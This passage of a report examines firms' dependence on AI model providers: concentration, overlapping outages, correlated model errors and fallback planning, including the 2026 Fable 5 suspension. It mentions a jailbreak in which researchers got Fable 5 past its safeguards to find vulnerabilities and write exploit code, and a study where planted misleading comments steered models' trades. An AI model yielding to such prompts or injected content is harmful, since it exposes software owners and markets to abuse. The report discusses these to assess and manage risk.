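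In the same survey, 43% of regulators were concerned about concentration, compared with 28% of financial firms. Both groups may be right about their own positions, because a firm bears the losses from its own interruption, while a regulator also has to consider every firm's assistant stopping at once. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes common technologies and providers as a source of deeper interconnections across the financial system. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms, as could a successful attack on its provider.

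Financial surveys also cover only the financial sector. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of single points of failure that cut across sectors, because the same few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education. Neither developers nor regulators can easily monitor such a wide range of uses. A bank's own model may work while the law firm handling its property sales, which uses a different provider, cannot operate. Model development is also geographically concentrated. The United States produced 64.5% of the notable models developed in 2024 and China 24.2%, so a decision by one government could cut off a foreign firm's access to several providers.

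Some evidence suggests that a shared dependence already affects markets. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. These associations do not prove that outages cause the changes. If they do, the effect probably arises because thousands of individuals consult the chatbot, a dependency that hardly any firm would think to record.

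### What authorities could measure

The FSB proposed a set of indicators in October 2025 for tracking these dependencies across a financial system. The main ones are:

| What the authority wants to know | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Reliance on outside suppliers | Share of AI applications that third parties implement; share built on pre-trained models; share of other bought-in software that relies on AI |
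| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services and their providers; AI services listed in firms' recovery plans |
| Concentration | Number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected ones; exposure to particular countries; providers' market shares |
| Substitutability | Cost and time of switching; relative price and performance of widely used services; number of competitive providers |
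| Importance to the system | Number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations use third-party AI, and the share of the sector's assets held by institutions in that position |

The phrase "closely connected" deals with the Cloud X problem if somebody has traced the connections. Most of the other indicators are totals from firms' registers, so their quality depends on what each firm has recorded. The Bank of England's June *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that a workshop on concentration at the meeting called for a shared understanding of firms' relationships with AI providers. Until firms report those relationships in the same form, an authority cannot simply add them up.

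Authorities are furthest behind in assessing substitutability, or how easily firms could switch providers. The FSB's early 2025 survey of its members drew 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many authorities asked firms about third-party AI and a few asked which uses were critical, but there was little sign that any assessed substitutability in depth. Fewer than half collected data annually, and none more often. The Cambridge researchers found that nearly half of regulators had no plans to start collecting data on third-party AI dependence within two years.

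Public model rankings are a poor substitute for mapping an organisation's own dependence. Two models may do equally well on a test, but a bank with 400 prompts written for one might need four months to rewrite and check them for the other. Only the bank can estimate that time, and its estimate will be a guess until it has tried switching.

### The case for concentration

A few large providers may be safer than many small ones. A large provider can spread the cost of a security team over thousands of customers, and when it fixes a fault that one customer finds, all the others benefit. A small developer would struggle to afford monitoring as extensive as OpenAI's. The FSB accepts that well-resourced suppliers can improve a firm's cyber and operational resilience, and warns that a firm with too many suppliers may find its systems too complex to manage. But a provider with thousands of customers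 is also a more rewarding target for attackers.

Suppose a hundred firms all use one large provider that is down one day in 1,000. Alternatively, each firm could use its own small provider, which is down five days in 1,000 and fails independently of the others. The average firm would lose about nine hours a year with the large provider and almost two days with a small one, so any firm choosing for itself should choose the large provider.

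The sector may be better off with the small providers. The large provider fails about once every three years, and all hundred firms stop together. With small providers, more than five firms are down on the same day less than once in two centuries. If harm is proportional to the number of firms down, the large provider causes a fifth as much as the small ones. But if customers can cope with one closed bank by using another, harm rises faster than the number of firms down. If it rises with the square of that number, the large provider causes about thirteen times as much harm as the small ones.

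The disagreement therefore depends on how much more reliable the large providers are, how independent the small ones would be, and how steeply harm rises as more firms fail at once. Independence is the weakest assumption in the example, because small providers often rent computers from the same few cloud companies.

A good register maps part of a firm's dependence on model providers. It shows which services would stop together in an outage, whether supposedly separate providers share a host, and how long each service would take to move to another provider. Pooling registers across firms would show how many banks would lose payment screening on the same day.

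A register cannot establish how secure a provider is. A firm can record a provider's certificates and past outages, but it cannot inspect the provider's defences, and it has no experience of the providers it didn't choose. A short clean record is also weak evidence. If a provider has gone two years without a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 failures a year, at 95% confidence. The FSB's list of indicators includes notifications of incidents at third-party AI providers, which would help more than any one firm's records. A few years of reports from hundreds of firms, covering large and small providers, would contain enough failures to compare the providers.

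## Whether a second provider protects against failure

A firm that finds a single provider behind an important service will usually consider adding a second. The second model can stand in when the first is unavailable, or run beside it and check its answers. A stand-in is useless if both providers go down at once. Checking only helps if the models make different mistakes, and they can make the same ones even when both providers are running normally. The firm has to examine outages and mistakes separately, because independence in one does not imply independence in the other.

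### How often two services fail together

Suppose two services are each available 99.5% of the time. A firm that relies on one of them is without it for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the two fail independently, both are down for 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly separate systems from one shared cause, such as a fault at a cloud company that hosts both. Reliability engineers often summarise the danger in one number, β, the share of each system's downtime that comes from causes common to both. If each service is down with probability *u*, then

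probability that both are down ≈ β*u* + ((1 − β)*u*)²

The first term is the downtime the providers share, and the second is the chance overlap of their remaining downtime. With β at 10%, the first is 4.4 hours a year and the second is 11 minutes.

| Share of downtime with a common cause (β) | Both services down, per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |
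| 100% | 44 hours |

A second provider is still worth having even if 10% of downtime is shared, since it removes about nine tenths of the downtime. If the shared causes affect all three providers, adding a third saves only the 11 minutes when the first two fail together by chance. Choosing a backup with half as much shared downtime would save more than two hours.

The dependency register can show that two providers share a host, but it doesn't supply a value for β. OpenAI's explanations of three outages in July 2026 give some idea of what to expect. OpenAI (2026) attributed a 40-minute outage on 14 July to a change in how it routed web traffic, and about 85 minutes of disruption on 25 July to an incompatible configuration update. Neither cause would have affected a rival. The outage on 23 July lasted 6 hours and 42 minutes and began when network maintenance went wrong at an infrastructure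 provider. According to OpenAI, that provider's automatic defences against hostile traffic then caused a second wave of disruption.

A supplier caused only one of the three outages, but about three quarters of the disrupted time. That time counts towards β only if the backup provider uses the same supplier in the same region. Three incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that counting incidents can understate the risk from suppliers, because supplier failures may last longer.

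A firm can collect better data by sending a short test request to both providers every minute and recording which ones fail. If each provider is available 99.5% of the time and their failures have no shared causes, the firm should see about 13 minutes of joint failure in a year. Even a year's log will be weak evidence, since those minutes will come from a few events. The calculation leaves out withdrawals, such as the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

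### The outages of 3 September 2026

Three leading providers had outages on the same morning in September. Outages are common (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*), but it is unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down together.

| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | Outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
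| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 for the routing error, 16:55 for the whole incident | Routing error |

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start times of the Claude and Grok outages, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* gives the length of Grok's. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times of OpenAI's routing error. OpenAI later recorded more errors, and Pulsetic's copy of its status updates, *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), shows the incident open until 16:55.

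All three services had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, or about an hour and a half counting the whole of OpenAI's incident up to Claude's recovery. At the 13 minutes a year expected by chance, that is between two and a half and seven years' worth of overlap. Claude and Grok overlapped for 2 hours and 46 minutes, or nearly 13 years' worth. None of the outages was complete. The companies reported raised error rates or problems for some users, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic updates that named only three models, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

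Claude and Grok began to fail within about seven minutes of each other, and a shared data centre is a plausible explanation. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic was a compute partner. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had rented Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre, which is in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month.

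This account has gaps. Anthropic did not name an outside supplier, and SpaceXAI did not name the partners. SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 after struggling to connect the site to its other data centres, so Claude and Grok may not have been running in the same buildings. In that case, the fault would have to be in something the buildings shared, such as a power supply or a network link.

ChatGPT's outage is harder to fit into the same explanation. It began about 80 minutes after Claude's, and OpenAI's explanation resembles the one it gave for its own mistake on 14 July. The overlap could plausibly be a coincidence. Suppose Claude has 40 three-hour outages a year and ChatGPT has three outages a month, all at random times. A ChatGPT outage would then begin during a Claude outage about once every two years. Outages probably cluster in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making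 changes, which would make chance overlaps more common.

Another possibility is that users who couldn't reach one service overloaded the next. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) repeats this idea from online discussion. A partial precedent is June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had overlapping outages, and Perplexity was over capacity after a surge in requests (Tech Newsday, *AI meltdown*, 2024). OpenAI did not mention a surge in September 2026. But its routing change of 14 July caused problems by sending too much traffic to too few machines, so extra users could have made a similar error worse.

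This kind of failure matters most when the backup is much smaller than the main provider. If a service with 100 million users fails and half of them move to a service with 10 million, the smaller service must handle six times its usual load. In the reverse case, the larger service's load rises by only 5%. Neither a register of shared suppliers nor a test on a quiet day would reveal this danger.

CircleID reports that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and the network company Cloudflare had announced no major incident at the time, and that nobody had demonstrated a shared upstream failure. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google confirmed no outage. On this evidence, the best guess is that Claude and Grok failed from a shared cause and OpenAI had a separate error. A firm that used Claude with Grok as its backup would have lost both almost at once. If its backup had been ChatGPT,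 it would have had about 80 minutes before ChatGPT began to fail too.

Rivals rent computers from each other, which makes such pairings difficult to judge from company names. By November 2026, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). A provider may use rented machines only to train new models, and losing those machines would not interrupt customers. A firm choosing a backup should therefore ask both providers which data centres answer its requests.

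### Why user reports do not measure downtime

Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working, has published the longest public comparison of disruption across AI services. It examined 3.72 million US reports over 471 days, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026, for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud companies. It counted a "high-signal disruption day" each time a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports for the period.

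The four AI services had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), another account of the study, by the analyst Luke Kehoe, attributes the disruptions to rapid growth, cloud failures and more complex uses of AI.

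Claude had almost no reports until July 2025, when adoption rose. Ookla judged the busy months against a median that the quiet months had pulled down, so its figures do not show that Claude was down twenty times as often as ChatGPT. Suppose a service gets 20 reports on a normal day for the first eight months and 150 on a normal day after that. Its median for the period is 20, so a later day with 250 reports counts as a disruption, although that is less than twice the number then normal.

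The ten-fold threshold is harder to reach for a service that was already popular, because its median is high. ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports among AI services, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025, but only two disruption days in the following quarter.

The number of reports also depends on how many people noticed a fault and chose to report it. A ten-minute fault at noon may produce more reports than a three-hour fault at night, and a bank whose software calls a model directly will probably phone its provider instead of visiting Downdetector. On 3 September, people reported faults in Gemini that Google never confirmed. Company status pages can also understate how long an interruption lasts. When OpenAI marked its September incident as resolved, it added that some Codex users might have to pair their mobile devices again. For any who did, the interruption lasted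 longer than the official one.

For a firm choosing a backup, it would be more useful to know how many days both services were disrupted. Claude had 39 disruption days in a 90-day quarter and Gemini had seven, so chance alone would produce about three shared days (39 × 7 / 90), and about one for Claude and ChatGPT. A handful of shared days would therefore not show whether the disruptions had common causes.

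Ookla's clearest evidence of shared causes is two serious cloud failures, Amazon's on 20 October 2025 and Microsoft's nine days later, which both disrupted users of AI services. A firm should give these two cases more weight than the rise from six to 51, because the mechanism is known.

### When two working models make the same mistake

In a monoculture, many decisions rest on the same model, or on models that make similar errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) formalised the idea. As *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the model, two firms hire one candidate each, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate public one. The private algorithms err independently of each other.

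Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under plausible assumptions, two firms can end up with worse employees on average when both switch from private hiring algorithms to a somewhat more accurate public one. Such a public algorithm exists however accurate the private ones are, and each firm should prefer it whatever the other does. If the public algorithm underrates the best candidate, both firms may pass that person over, whereas with private algorithms the second firm to hire evaluates the remaining candidates independently.

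The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In an example with three candidates, rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings in which each additional ordering mistake makes a ranking less likely. If each firm's private algorithm puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, the two firms together miss that candidate in 11.6% of cases. If they share an algorithm that puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, they miss that candidate in 12.7% of cases.

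Whether the theory applies to language models depends on how similar their errors are. Kim and colleagues measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Across more than 350 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to the summary in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). If models chose independently among three equally tempting wrong options, they would agree 33% of the time. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, which explains some of the difference, but Kim and colleagues also linked the agreement to shared model designs. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that such agreement grows as models become more capable.

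Similar errors in two models matter much less when the second model is a backup than when it checks the first one's work. If an insurer's backup model misreads the same unusual claims as the main one, switching to it during an outage leaves the insurer no worse off than usual. Some similarity is even convenient, because staff already know which errors to look for. But a second model used to catch the first one's mistakes will miss every mistake they share.

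### The evidence from simulated markets

Ross and colleagues tested whether models from different providers behave more independently than models from the same provider. They gave seven language models 64 trading situations that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They ran each model five times per situation and averaged its trades.

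Ross and colleagues then removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained. A model that buys an asset worth $120 for $100 is helping to correct the price, so it isn't a problem if every model does the same. They were interested in the remaining trades, which include responses to trends and news. A model may have a good reason for these trades, but they can push the price in the wrong direction if all the models make them.

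Averaging over more models removes only the part of the remainder that they don't share. For *N* models whose remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ,

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as *N* grows. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010. A second model would reduce the variance by about a quarter, to roughly 0.016, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only about half.

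The correlation between two models rose with their average capability on both general measures the researchers used. Whether the two came from the same provider made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more diverse models from more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failure. They add that two strong models from different companies resembled each other more than two weak models from the same company.

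If this is right, a firm that buys its checking model from a rival company gets less independence than it expects. But the evidence is rather thin. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent observations. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven include only three same-company pairs. With so few, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect of sharing a provider. The capability measures also give inconsistent rankings for one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, which is third from the top on one and second from the bottom on the other.

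Averaging five runs probably also raised the correlations, because it removes the random variation present in a single decision. The researchers' own theory allows for some benefit from mixing model families. They divide the remainder into a part that comes from a model's family, a part that comes from circumstances all the models share, and random noise. Mixing families removes the correlation that comes from family but not the correlation that comes from shared circumstances.

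Their simulated market shows why the shared circumstances matter. Language models traded a single asset alongside random traders for 100 rounds, while its true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. With only language models trading, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking depended on how strongly each model responded to a given price gap. When the models had accurate information, their similarity did not harm the average result.

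Ross and colleagues next showed every model eight comments per round, all claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. If the estimate is 120 and the price is 100, a model that lowers the estimate accordingly will value the asset below 100 and sell when it should buy. In a market made up only of language models, the average error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. The share of trades that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% for all three models with harmless comments to 42% for Sonnet, 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini.

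This is a severe test, since the comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, and the result may partly reflect their following that instruction. Every simulated market also used a single family of models, so the test does not show how much a second provider would help. But it does show a risk that a firm can reduce without changing providers. If both of a bank's models read the same wrong credit file, they may well agree on the wrong answer. A checker that uses a different source has a better chance of catching the error.

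### Weaknesses that models inherit

An attacker can also look for inputs that fool many models at once. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* proposes measuring this danger by the smallest number of different attacks needed to defeat a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group. In a group of ten, the score for defeating 80% is 0.1 if a single malicious prompt defeats eight models, and 0.8 if each of the eight needs its own prompt.

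In one experiment, researchers took 20 image classifiers of varied designs and trained them further on handwritten digits labelled by a single "teacher" model. Each classifier was about as easy to defeat individually as before, but attackers needed noticeably fewer different attacks to defeat 85% of them. Testing the models individually would not have revealed this change. The researchers also found lower scores among language models trained on the outputs of a common teacher.

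The experiment uses digit classifiers, which are very different from a bank's fraud model, and assumes an attacker who can inspect every model's internal workings. Still, a firm should ask which models its backup learned from and not count a copy of its main model as an independent check.

### Doubts about the danger of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics have exaggerated the harm of monoculture. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 hiring model that expressed this concern mathematically. Hedden and Raghavan's paper is mostly about hiring and does not deal with outages.

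The best-known objection to a shared algorithm is that a candidate rejected by one firm will be rejected by all the others. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the number of algorithms. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate who comes second at the first firm may be first among those who remain when the next firm hires. A shared algorithm may change who misses out, but it is unclear whether those people are more likely to belong to one social group.

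They are also unconvinced that monoculture gives people too little control over their prospects, or too much opportunity to game the system. When firms use separate algorithms, people who can afford to send many applications have an advantage. A shared algorithm gives everyone the same test to game, but a candidate facing separate algorithms can still pick one firm and game its test.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several independent algorithms of equal accuracy together contain more information than any one of them, and firms using them are more likely to try unfamiliar kinds of candidate. But firms could all use a single algorithm that combines the separate ones, for instance by averaging their scores. It would do at least as well as the separate algorithms and often better, although Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether combining them is practical.

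The reply about jobs is persuasive where the number of places is fixed, but many of the decisions that worry a bank have no such limit. If ten banks share one model, an applicant whom ten separate models would have judged differently from one another may get no loan at all. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people succeed under separate algorithms if every firm accepts anyone above a fixed score. They set this aside because it implies extra jobs, but banks can make extra loans. Fraud differs even more from hiring, because if every bank's model misses the same trick, no other bank's success makes up for the loss. An insurer that covers many of those banks may also face all their claims together.

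A single firm can follow their suggestion of combining models by running two on each case, without waiting for its industry to agree. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a shared algorithm makes faults easier to find, because the results follow directly from one ranking. A firm that combines models should therefore keep each model's answer as well as the combined result, or it will be hard to tell which model went wrong.

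### Testing two models on the firm's own cases

An insurer can run two particular models on its own past cases and count the errors they share to find out how often both will misread the same claims. It can't get that rate from the published studies.

A test for shared errors should use hard cases, because errors on easy ones are too rare. If two models are each wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, the expected number of shared errors in 2,000 cases is less than one. The rule for choosing cases must not depend on either model. The test could use claims that staff referred to a senior colleague or that customers appealed. It should not use claims chosen because the current model got them wrong, since that model's error rate on them would be 100%. People must also settle the right answers before anyone sees the models' outputs.

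Suppose the insurer tests 200 hard claims. Model A gets 40 wrong and Model B gets 30 wrong. If their errors are unrelated,

expected shared errors = 200 × (40/200) × (30/200) = 6

If the two models' errors were independent, the insurer would usually find between two and ten claims that both get wrong. If it finds 18, the models share errors at three times the expected rate of six. B is then right on only 22 of the 40 claims that A gets wrong, instead of the expected 34.

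Some of the excess may arise because certain claims are difficult for any model. The insurer can check by grouping the claims by difficulty. Suppose half are easier, with each model wrong on 5 of 100, and half are harder, with A wrong on 35 and B on 25. By chance, we would then expect 0.25 shared errors among the easier claims and 8.75 among the harder ones, or 9 in total. Difficulty raises the expected number from 6 to 9, and the other nine shared errors suggest that the two models have weaknesses in common. A different second model might avoid those nine, so it is worth testing more than one candidate.

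The insurer should also record whether the models give the same wrong answer, because comparing them reveals an error only when they disagree. Suppose they give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 shared errors. Staff would then have to review 40 claims: 22 where only A is wrong, 12 where only B is wrong, and 6 where both are wrong in different ways. They would catch 28 of A's 40 errors and miss the 12 identical ones. Whether that justifies paying for a second model and reviewing a fifth of hard claims depends on what an error costs.

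The insurer can make the test more informative by including another model from A's own provider. If that model shares about as many errors with A as B does, the rival company offers no extra protection against mistakes, though it may still be the better choice for outages. The insurer can also plant the same false statement in the documents for 20 claims and count how often both models accept it. It should repeat the whole test whenever either provider changes its model.

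## Planning for the loss of a model or provider

An insurer that has tested a second model still needs a way to switch its work to that model, perhaps outside working hours. How much time it has to switch depends on how it loses the first model.

### Ways to lose a model

| Cause | Usual notice | Example from 2026 | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | None | Errors across several Claude models for 3 hours 45 minutes on 16 July | Often every model from the provider, for minutes or hours |
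| Silent change of version | None | Hidden weakening of some Fable 5 answers until 11 June | Correct answers, while the service looks normal |
| Government order | Hours | Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June | One model or a whole provider, for an unknown time |
| Price or policy change | Days or weeks | Plan to take Fable 5 out of subscriptions | Affordable or permitted use |
| Retirement | Weeks or months | End of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on 15 June | One version, permanently |
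| Financial failure | Unknown | None among the leading providers | Possibly everything the provider sells |

A model's retirement is the easiest loss to plan for because the date is known in advance. Claude Marketplaces, a newsletter for Claude users, warned readers in early July that Opus 4.1 would be retired on 5 August.

Customers can't respond to a change they don't know about. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Fable 5's safeguards at first weakened the answers to some requests without notice to the developer. From 11 June, Anthropic openly sent such requests to its older model Opus 4.8 and returned a machine-readable reason.

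Providers can announce price changes at short notice and then postpone them. On 30 June, Anthropic told subscribers that they would have to pay separately for Fable 5 after 7 July. Mangalam (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 is leaving subscriptions, but maybe not for good*, reported that the company hoped to bring the model back into subscriptions when capacity allowed. After complaints, Anthropic extended the deadline to 12 July. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported the extension at about the time the first deadline passed.

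A provider's policy can also prevent a customer from using a model that still works. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days because some misuse shows up only across many requests. According to Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, customers cannot opt out. A law firm that has promised its clients not to let suppliers store their documents therefore cannot use the model for those clients.

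A bankrupt provider might keep running for months under an administrator, or stop on the day its cloud host refuses further credit. A customer would probably read about the trouble beforehand but should not assume the provider will have money left to help it move.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted Project Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

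At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

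Anthropic complied but objected. It had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. The company argued that no leading developer could release anything new if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

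Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in later tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one exploit, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds this defence awkward for a company that also presents its model as uniquely dangerous. The two claims are compatible if the jailbreak unlocked only skills that weaker models also have. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and matching the flaws in one report does not show what else the same technique might have made Fable 5 do.

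Customers kept access to Fable 5 for only a few hours after the letter arrived. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The 36th attempt succeeded, and the 37th failed at 9:59 pm Eastern time, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter, with a "not found" error and a message recommending Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own applications, new sessions fell back to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, according to Claude Marketplaces.

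Customers who bought Fable 5 through other companies also lost access. Amazon's cloud business revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request (IsDown, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). GitHub suspended the model throughout Copilot but kept the other Claude models (GitHub, 2026). Vercel, whose gateway connects software to models from many providers, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when access would return.

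Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, moved customers' automated agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) classes the incident as minor, although it lasted 18 days and 19 hours. Notion could treat the long loss of Fable 5 as minor partly because it had another model to run the agents.

More than a hundred executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it took the best models away from security teams. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that the halt would cut short early experiments with defensive uses (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, described the Chinese company Zhipu as filling the gap with its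 GLM-5.2 model. These accounts show frustration and lost time but do not quantify customers' losses.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, but Amazon's cloud customers waited longer.

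In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests and sends them to Opus 4.8.

The restored model was noticeably less useful for some users. rentierdigital, a blogger, logged 42 requests over four days and found that another model had answered 29 of them. The flagged sessions involved authentication and a security audit, while writing and planning sessions always went through. One person's log is weak evidence about the average customer, but the pattern suggests that a security firm got a less useful product on 1 July than a publisher did.

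### Losing one model or the whole provider

In June, a firm could often carry on by changing the model's name in its software to Opus 4.8. It kept its contract, its supplier approval and most of its prompts. A firm that loses a provider loses all of these and has to start again with another company, unless it has already set up a replacement.

Some organisations had faced the loss of an entire provider in February 2026. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Defense Department and its partners could then no longer use Anthropic's products. Switching to another Anthropic model, such as Opus, would therefore not have helped them.

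An outage can have the same effect for a few hours. The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports errors across several Claude models on 23 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended. Anthropic's status page shows, however, that most models recovered from the 16 July errors before Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, so an older Claude model could have helped later in that incident.

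Firms should also prepare for a partial loss of access. The June order concerned nationality, and another provider might be able to check users' nationality and cut off only some of them. Steptoe, a law firm, points out that global firms might then have to decide who may use which tool by citizenship instead of by role. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find out which users, business units and countries have access, including indirect access through other software. A bank with half its engineers in India could find that the model still works but the people who maintain the system are not allowed to use it.

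### Setting a tolerance for wrong answers

The plan starts by setting how much disruption each service can take. Shelby wants impact tolerances to cover correctness as well as availability, with firms deciding in advance what level of error counts as a model failure. A building society might accept four hours without the software that reads mortgage applicants' payslips, and an error rate of up to 5% while it is running, up from the usual 2%.

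Someone then has to measure the errors. Shelby recommends testing the model on a set of cases with known answers, often called a canary set, and watching for changes in the incoming cases. The society needs both. If the model's answers to a fixed set of old payslips change, the model or its settings have probably changed. Staff have to check a sample of recent cases too, because the old payslips will not show that the society has begun lending to agency workers whose payslips have an unfamiliar layout.

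Suppose an organisation checks 200 recent payslips each week and treats nine or more errors as a breach. At the normal error rate, chance alone produces a breach in about 2% of weeks, or roughly one false alarm a year. If the error rate rises to 5%, the check has a 67% chance of catching the rise in any one week and an 89% chance within two weeks.

The delay matters because wrong answers accumulate:

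extra wrong cases = (current error rate − normal error rate) × cases per day × days until the switch

With 500 payslips a day and ten working days, that is 0.03 × 500 × 10 = 150 extra misread payslips. If the society cannot accept 150, it has to check more often or use a larger sample. It should decide how many it can accept before it designs the sampling, since a 5% limit that takes a month to enforce allows twice as much harm as one that takes two weeks.

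### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Works when the firm loses | Time to switch | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | One model | Minutes, once tested | Fails with the provider, and will retire too |
| Rival provider | The main provider | Minutes if prepared, otherwise weeks or months | Needs its own prompts and approvals; may share hosts, laws or errors |
| Open-weight model run in-house | Any outside provider | Minutes if the machines are running | Needs hardware and specialists; origin may be a concern |
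| People or fixed rules | Every model | Hours for people, minutes for rules | People are slow and lose practice; rules handle only simple decisions |

**An older model from the same provider** takes the least work to prepare as a backup, but firms forget that it has its own retirement date. A firm using Fable 5 with Opus 4 as its backup would have lost Fable 5 on Friday 12 June and Opus 4 on Monday 15 June.

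**A rival provider** protects against more kinds of loss, but a common cause, such as a legal restriction, can still make both providers unavailable. Mishcon de Reya notes that the most capable models come mainly from a few companies under US jurisdiction, and that the US government can unilaterally cut off every user outside the country. A British bank that backs up Anthropic with OpenAI is still exposed to this risk because both companies are under US jurisdiction.

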